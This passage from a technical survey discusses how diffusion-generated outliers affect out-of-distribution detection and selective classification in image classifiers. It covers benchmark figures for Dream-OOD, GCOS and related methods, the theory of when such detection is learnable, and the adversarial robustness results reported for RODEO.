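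The FPR95 values may also depend on very few images. All five MVTec values are multiples of 1/65, and all the dog values are multiples of 1/20. If the tests had 65 and 20 images, NCIS produced 13 fewer false positives than GCOS on MVTec and two more on dogs.

The retinal results partly support the concern about Stable Diffusion. Both diffusion methods had a worse FPR95 than training without outliers, although their AUROC was better. However, GCOS averaged an FPR95 of 80.0% over five runs, hardly better than the 81.5% without outliers, so the task is difficult even for a method that doesn't use a diffusion model.

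Results on the other datasets support this concern less. Stable Diffusion can generate dogs, yet Dream-OOD's outliers lowered AUROC on dogs by nearly ten points. Dream-OOD's encoder has to learn from the training images, and 1,394 may be too few. NCIS did very well on MVTec, a highly specialised dataset. Outliers evidently don't have to look realistic to be useful, as ATOL's success with an untrained generator also suggests.

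GCOS is much faster than the diffusion methods, adding about 0.6 seconds per batch of training images for 100 classes. On ImageNet-100, it had an average FPR95 of 27.6%, against 28.4% for VOS in the same setup. The Dream-OOD paper reported 49.0% for VOS. In the GCOS comparison, both methods started from a network already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which probably explains most of the difference between the two VOS results. With this pretraining, VOS also did better than the published result for NCIS.

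### Diffusion models trained for one domain

Doorenbos and colleagues propose using domain-specific diffusion models in future work. A model trained only on normal images learns to generate normal images, so this approach would still need a separate method to make the outliers abnormal.

In manufacturing, researchers often train the generator on a few real defects. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) describes two such generators. AnomalyDiffusion generates only the damaged region, while DualAnoDiff uses two linked diffusion processes to generate the whole image and the damaged part together, which also shows where the defect is. DualAnoDiff's developers report better detection and localisation. However, a generator trained on scratches mainly produces more scratches, whereas Dream-OOD and its successors try to prepare a classifier for outliers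 that nobody has examples of.

*REDiff-AD* (2026) points out that generators normally require more computation and another stored model for every new product or defect. It edits images by example, without further training, and argues that text alone can't reproduce the fine colour and texture of a defect. *Training-Free Anomaly Generation via Dual-Attention Enhancement in Diffusion Model* (2025) keeps Stable Diffusion unchanged but gives the normal parts of the picture more influence on the defect as it forms. *FLASH* (2026) needs only normal images. It generates a small set of defects, cuts them out, and pastes them onto many pictures, which makes image generation an estimated 13.8 times faster than with AnoStyler, another generator.

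According to *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025), unstable or unrealistic samples can make a detector worse and should be filtered out. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) found that results on benchmark datasets did not carry over to real load carriers, the boxes factories use to move parts. A classifier trained only on synthetic defects had an AUROC of 65% on real ones, while three unsupervised methods that used the same kind of synthetic defect reached 87% to 90%. The synthetic defects came from procedural noise rather than a diffusion model, but a diffusion model's defects could also differ too much from real ones.

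Medical researchers have used domain-specific diffusion models for related purposes. *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology* presents CytoDiffusion, which was trained on 32,619 images and generates images of blood cells that look indistinguishable from real ones. The model itself classifies cells and detects unfamiliar types, so there is no need to generate outliers for another classifier. *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) generates extra pictures of skin lesions and uses an OOD filter to keep only the in-distribution ones, much as Dream-ID generates extra pictures of known classes. *Conditional diffusion models for guided anomaly detection in brain images* (2025) trains on artificial abnormalities, but it makes them by altering maps of real lesions with a simulated fluid flow, and its diffusion model learns to reconstruct the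 healthy brain.

*Know Your Space* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of making synthetic data for energy-based detectors of unfamiliar medical images. The best combination used varied outliers in pixel space and extra ID examples in latent space, which suggests that generating medical outliers as pictures could be worthwhile. CytoDiffusion generates realistic cells, so a specialised generator might be able to supply such pictures. A direct test would be to run NCIS with a generator trained on retinal images and compare the outliers with those from Stable Diffusion.

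## What generated outliers do for safe prediction

Safe prediction means answering when the answer is likely to be right, and otherwise abstaining or handing the input to a person. Researchers call this selective classification. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) defines it as answering if a confidence score $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$ and abstaining otherwise. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) describes the purpose as passing doubtful inputs to human decision-makers so that the error rate on the rest falls to an acceptable level.

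Such a system can make three errors:

- It accepts an OOD input. Its answer is then always wrong, because none of its classes applies.
- It rejects an ID input that it would have classified correctly.
- It accepts an ID input and misclassifies it.

FPR95 measures only the first error, at a fixed rate of ID rejections. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) points out that OOD detection separates unknown inputs from all ID inputs, whereas selective classification separates correctly classified ID inputs from everything else. If a detector rejects a blurred photo of a hen that the classifier would have called a partridge, the rejection counts as an error in OOD detection, even though it prevented a wrong answer.

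### Ten thousand inputs

If a system receives 10,000 inputs, 100 of them OOD, and its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, it rejects 495 of the 9,900 ID inputs, however good the detector is. The table shows this case and one in which half the inputs are OOD, using the ImageNet-100 averages from Du and colleagues and from Sun and Liu. An "alarm" is any rejection, and a true alarm is the rejection of an OOD input.

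| Detector | OOD inputs | OOD accepted | ID rejected | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 100 | 49 | 495 | 9% |
| Dream-OOD | 100 | 39 | 495 | 11% |
| SBOG, robust encoder | 100 | 15 | 495 | 15% |
| Energy score | 5,000 | 2,434 | 250 | 91% |
| Dream-OOD | 5,000 | 1,938 | 250 | 92% |
| SBOG, robust encoder | 5,000 | 738 | 250 | 94% |

When outliers are rare, Dream-OOD catches ten more of them than the energy score, but a person who reviews its 556 alarms still finds about eight ID inputs for every OOD one. Better generated outliers can't improve this ratio much, because even a perfect detector would raise 595 alarms at this threshold, only 17% of them true. Reducing the false alarms requires a looser threshold. Accepting 99% of ID inputs would cut them to 99, but FPR95 doesn't measure how many outliers would then pass.

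When half the inputs are OOD, nearly all of every detector's alarms are correct, and the number of outliers a detector accepts matters more. Dream-OOD then prevents about 500 wrong answers that the energy score would let through, and SBOG prevents another 1,200.

### Wrong answers about known classes

Du gives this line of research two aims: accurate predictions on ID data and reliable handling of OOD data. A classifier can do fairly well at both and still misclassify one ID input in eight without warning. This roughly happens on ImageNet-100, where accuracy is 87.64% without outliers and 87.54% with Dream-OOD.

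The Dream-OOD classifier misclassifies about 1,234 of the 9,900 ID inputs in the first case. Even if all 495 ID inputs it rejects were among these, it would still give wrong answers for 739 ID inputs, compared with 39 outliers. It probably rejects some correctly classified inputs too. If it rejected correctly and incorrectly classified inputs at the same rate, about 62 of the 495 rejections would prevent a misclassification, roughly the same as the number of outliers it catches (61).

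The 0.1-point drop in accuracy also matters here because it adds about ten misclassified inputs, which could offset the ten outliers that Dream-OOD catches and the energy score misses. The drop may be due to chance, but it shows that when outliers are rare, even a small loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of better detection. If half the inputs are OOD, the same drop adds only five misclassifications, while Dream-OOD prevents 500 wrong answers.

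Generated pictures of the known classes might therefore help such a system more than generated outliers would. Dream-ID raised accuracy from 87.28% to 88.46%, which would mean about 117 fewer misclassified inputs among the 9,900.

The energy score is also poorly suited to finding misclassifications. In the earlier example, a picture with logits of 9 for *hen*, 3 for *jellyfish* and 1 for *ladybug* has an energy of −9.00 and a probability of 0.997 for *hen*. If the *jellyfish* logit rises to 8.8, the probability of *hen* falls to 0.55, but the energy also falls, to −9.60, which marks the picture as more familiar. A detector that uses only the energy therefore tends to accept pictures that strongly resemble two known classes, even though they are likely to be misclassified.

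### How outlier exposure affects misclassification detection

In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether outlier exposure helps a classifier recognise its own mistakes. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without 300,000 real outliers, and used the maximum softmax probability as the confidence score. Here, FPR95 is the share of misclassified inputs the system accepts when it accepts 95% of the correctly classified ones. Outlier exposure made FPR95 worse in all six comparisons, raising it by 3.6 to 8.6 percentage points.

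The table shows the results for one network, a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The last column uses the ordinary FPR95, averaged over six sets of OOD images.

| Method | Misclassified ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Energy score | 39.1% | 25.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 38.8% | 3.5% |
| OpenMix | 22.1% | 16.9% |

Whether outlier exposure helps overall depends on how common outliers are. If we assume that it leaves accuracy unchanged at 95.9% and ignore the slight difference between the two thresholds, then with 100 outliers among 10,000 inputs, the ordinary classifier gives about 163 wrong answers and the one trained with outlier exposure gives about 161. The second classifier accepts far fewer outliers, but it also accepts more misclassifications, which nearly cancels the benefit. With 5,000 outliers, outlier exposure is clearly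 better, reducing the number of wrong answers from about 2,100 to about 250.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss, which pushes the class probabilities of outliers towards uniform. They found that this also lowers the classifier's confidence on ID pictures it classifies correctly, which makes its correct predictions harder to tell from its mistakes. The loss also packs each class more tightly in feature space. This makes the classes easier to separate from distant outliers but removes information about which ID pictures are difficult.

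Dream-OOD's loss acts on the energy and doesn't train the model to output uniform probabilities, so it may do less harm. But a detector that scores inputs only by their energy has the weakness described above even without outlier training. A system could avoid this by using the energy to detect outliers and the softmax probability to detect likely mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, OpenMix, instead gives the classifier an extra class for outliers and blends each outlier with an ID picture. A blend of 70% hen and 30% outlier gets the label 0.7 *hen* and 0.3 *outlier*, which teaches the network to be uncertain about pictures between the known classes and everything else. Both parts are necessary. With a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier accepted 43.3% of misclassified inputs. The extra class alone lowered this to 40.0%, while blending with uniform labels raised it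 to 61.8%. The full method lowered it to 39.6% and improved accuracy from 94.3% to 95.0%.

OpenMix works best with outliers at a moderate distance from the in-distribution data, and even Gaussian noise gave some improvement. Images from Dream-OOD or its successors could replace the real outliers, though no published test of this has been found.

Later work confirms that detecting outliers and detecting mistakes are different problems. According to Shin and Kim, detectors that use distances in feature space consistently do worse than the softmax probability at finding misclassified inputs. Much of what the distances measure is how well the classes are separated, which the softmax probability already reflects. Their own method, CANARY, works as follows:

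1. Remove the main directions of variation from a picture's feature vector.
2. Measure the k-NN distance from what remains to correctly classified training pictures of the predicted class.
3. Combine this distance with the softmax probability, using a weight chosen on ID data.

CANARY matched or improved on the softmax probability in 382 of 385 tests with altered or unusual pictures of known classes. The gains are small when the softmax score is already good. They were 0.42 and 0.08 points of AUROC in two versions of the same network, and the version with the better softmax score had the smaller gain. Using the predicted class was also important. Distances to the whole training set, which GOOD uses for outliers, made the combined score worse for one network on difficult natural photographs.

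### Judging both kinds of mistake together

The probability that an answer is right is a product of two factors:

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = P(\text{ID} \mid x)\; P(\text{correct} \mid x, \text{ID}).$$

Suppose a certain kind of picture is equally common among ID and OOD inputs, and the classifier is right about such pictures 90% of the time when they are ID. If 1% of all inputs are OOD, its answer for such a picture has an 89% chance of being right. If half are OOD, the chance is 45%. Whether the classifier should answer may therefore depend on how common OOD inputs are, even when the picture and its scores are the same.

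Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, approximate this with two scores and two thresholds. Their system answers only if an OOD score marks the input as ID and the softmax probability is high enough. They evaluate it with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified. Recall is the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100.

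| Training | Scores | F1 with near-OOD inputs | F1 with far-OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax only | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| Ordinary | Softmax and ReAct | 67.4 | 58.4 |
| Ordinary | Softmax and k-NN distance | 67.7 | 58.3 |
| SURE+ | Softmax only | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| SURE+ | Softmax and k-NN distance | 70.7 | 64.5 |

Adding an OOD score helps with far-OOD inputs but hardly at all with near-OOD ones. Changing the training helps more. SURE+ combines stronger distortions of the training pictures with other techniques for stable training, and it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. A more accurate classifier gets more ID inputs right, which may explain much of SURE+'s advantage. The comparison of training methods doesn't include a classifier trained on auxiliary outliers, so it doesn't show whether Dream-OOD's pictures would add anything.

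Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, tested synthetic outliers in selective classification, but with text. They trained a language model, Llama-2 7B, to sort texts into two known classes and a third class for outliers, and tested it on four pairs of ID and OOD datasets with closely related content. Their model had a lower area under the risk curve than the confidence scores they compared it with, so it made fewer errors on the texts it answered. This suggests that synthetic outliers can help a system decide when to abstain, even with near-OOD inputs. However, a seven-billion-parameter model with an extra class for outliers is very different from a ResNet-34 with an energy score, so the result may not carry over.

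We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tests diffusion-generated outliers in selective classification of images. The closest work on images concerns generated training data in general. In *Breaking the Limits of Reliable Prediction via Generated Data*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) added many generated images to the training set and found that this made predictions much more reliable. Their ResNet-18 sometimes performed about as well as a vision transformer pretrained on a large real dataset.

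Researchers could test generated outliers without new images. They could run classifiers trained with and without the outliers on ID and OOD test images mixed in several proportions, and count all three errors. Published papers already report ID accuracy and FPR95 for most methods, but not how many of the misclassified ID images the detector accepts.

### What the threshold guarantees

A threshold that accepts 95% of a large sample of in-distribution (ID) pictures will accept about 95% of future ID pictures, provided they come from the same distribution. With a sample of 1,000, the true rate is typically within about 0.7 points of 95%. The sample can't be used to estimate how many outliers the threshold will accept, because it contains none.

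At the same threshold, Dream-OOD accepts 24% of the plant photographs in iNaturalist and 54% of the pictures in Textures. If all 100 outliers in the earlier example were textures, it would accept 54 of them instead of 39. Someone who knows only that the threshold accepts 95% of ID pictures can't tell which rate to expect, and the rate for a new kind of outlier could be higher than both.

A threshold chosen using one set of outliers may not suit others. Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 pictures as the outliers, then tested them on handwritten digits. With two scores, the F1 was 26.0, whereas the best thresholds for the digits would have given 31.9. Even one score with its best threshold would have given 30.3. Thresholds tuned on generated outliers would have the same problem, since these outliers may be easier or harder to detect than those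 that appear in use.

### When OOD detection is learnable

Some of these difficulties have a mathematical basis. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024; extended from a 2022 conference paper) examines when an algorithm can learn OOD detection from ID data alone. It considers a set of possible situations, each with an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a proportion of outliers. OOD detection is learnable for that set if one algorithm, given enough ID examples, comes as close as desired to the best achievable error in every situation. The best achievable error is the lowest that classifiers from a chosen family, such as neural networks of a certain size, can reach.

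The first impossibility result concerns overlap between ID and OOD data. Suppose toy hens make up 10% of the ID pictures and 10% of the OOD pictures, and the classifier handles everything else perfectly. If 1% of all inputs are OOD, accepting toy hens gives an error rate of 0.1% and rejecting them gives 9.9%. If 99% are OOD, the figures are reversed. ID training data contains no information about the proportion of outliers, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both situations. Without restrictions on the set of situations, OOD detection is therefore not learnable for any family of classifiers that includes a real choice between accepting and rejecting.

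Detection can be difficult even when ID data and outliers don't overlap, because an unfamiliar picture might be either an outlier or a rare ID example missing from the training data. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures meet this condition, but that offers little practical reassurance because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels.

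There are also positive results. If there are finitely many possible ID distributions and the inputs are bounded, learnability depends on a condition called compatibility, which requires one classifier to come close to the best possible error on both the ID data and every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when the outliers differ clearly from the ID pictures in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

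These limits still apply when the outliers are generated. Dream-OOD starts from ID data and a fixed diffusion model, so for given random seeds it is still an algorithm that turns ID data into a classifier. The diffusion model adds an assumption about where outliers are likely to lie. This can help a great deal when the assumption is right, but ID data can't confirm that it is.

The definition of learnability is also demanding because it requires the same rate of improvement in all situations. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lets the number of training examples needed depend on the distribution, which turns several of the negative results positive. Someone deploying a detector would still not know in advance how many examples are enough.

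### Adversarial inputs and RODEO

An attacker can defeat the detector by changing each pixel of an input very slightly in a calculated direction. These changes can make the detector accept outliers, which leads to wrong answers, or flag in-distribution pictures, which could overwhelm human reviewers with false alarms.

The benchmark results for Dream-OOD and its successors use pictures that nobody has altered in this way. *RODEO* tests outlier detectors under attack and also generates its own training outliers:

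1. Find words close in meaning to the class name, such as "nail" for *screw*, and add phrases for damaged versions, such as "broken screw". Discard words too close to the class name.
2. Add noise to a real ID picture, up to between 30% and 60% of the full diffusion process.
3. Remove the noise while steering the picture towards one of the words, using CLIP to measure how well they match.
4. Discard the picture if CLIP still matches it too closely to the original class.
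5. Train a classifier with an extra outlier class. Before each update, alter both ID pictures and outliers in the direction that most increases the loss.

The last step, adversarial training, exposes the network to attacks. Steps 2 to 4 resemble SONA's editing but add a check for pictures that are still in-distribution after editing.

The paper compares several sources of outliers, using the same adversarial training for each. Each detector learns one normal class or type of image and treats everything else as an outlier. The attacks take 1,000 small steps and alter both normal images and outliers. The figures are AUROC averaged over six datasets, which include small photographs, digits, industrial parts and medical scans.

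| Training outliers | Unaltered pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 54.8% | 7.1% |
| Dream-OOD | 62.4% | 22.7% |
| ImageNet pictures | 76.6% | 36.5% |
| RODEO | 85.1% | 65.6% |

A detector trained on Dream-OOD's pictures does far worse than chance when attacked. Training on real ImageNet pictures works better, with or without an attack. The paper argues that generating pictures from embeddings often changes their style as well as their content, which puts the outliers too far from the data. RODEO avoids much of this by starting from a real picture.

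However, this comparison puts Dream-OOD at a disadvantage. With only one class, the class has a probability of 1 whatever the encoder does, so the alignment loss is always zero and the encoder learns nothing. The result therefore depends heavily on how the method was adapted. Several of the datasets also contain images unlike those Stable Diffusion generates well. On lung images from COVID-19 patients, for instance, AUROC under attack was 0.1% with Dream-OOD's outliers and 58.3% with RODEO's.

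*RODEO* also gives a theoretical argument for near outliers. Normal data form a round Gaussian at the origin, test outliers form another centred at $a$, and training outliers form a third centred at $a'$. The classifier places its boundary halfway between the origin and $a'$. For an attacker who can move each point by a distance $\epsilon$, the sum of the error rates on normal data and test outliers is

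$$\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2} - \epsilon\right)\right] + \left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\lVert a\rVert\cos\theta - \tfrac{\lVert a'\rVert}{2} - \epsilon\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $a'$. Take $\epsilon = 0.5$ and test outliers at a distance of 4. If the training outliers lie in the same direction at the same distance, the two error rates average 6.7%. If they lie at a distance of 6, the boundary moves outwards, more test outliers pass, and the average rises to 15.7%.

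But the theorem assumes that training outliers are at least as far away as test outliers. Moving the training outliers in to a distance of 2 also gives 15.7%, because the classifier then rejects too much normal data. In this calculation, training outliers work best at the same distance as the test outliers, rather than as close as possible, and nobody knows that distance in advance.

With several known classes, RODEO's advantage over real outliers is less consistent. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 93.2% on unaltered pictures and 69.5% under attack. ATD, an earlier method that combines adversarial training with a fixed set of real outliers, reached 94.3% and about 69%. On CIFAR-100, RODEO reached 64.7% under attack, compared with 54.8% for ATD. A vision transformer that used the plain softmax score and had no adversarial training reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 without an attack and 0.0% with one.
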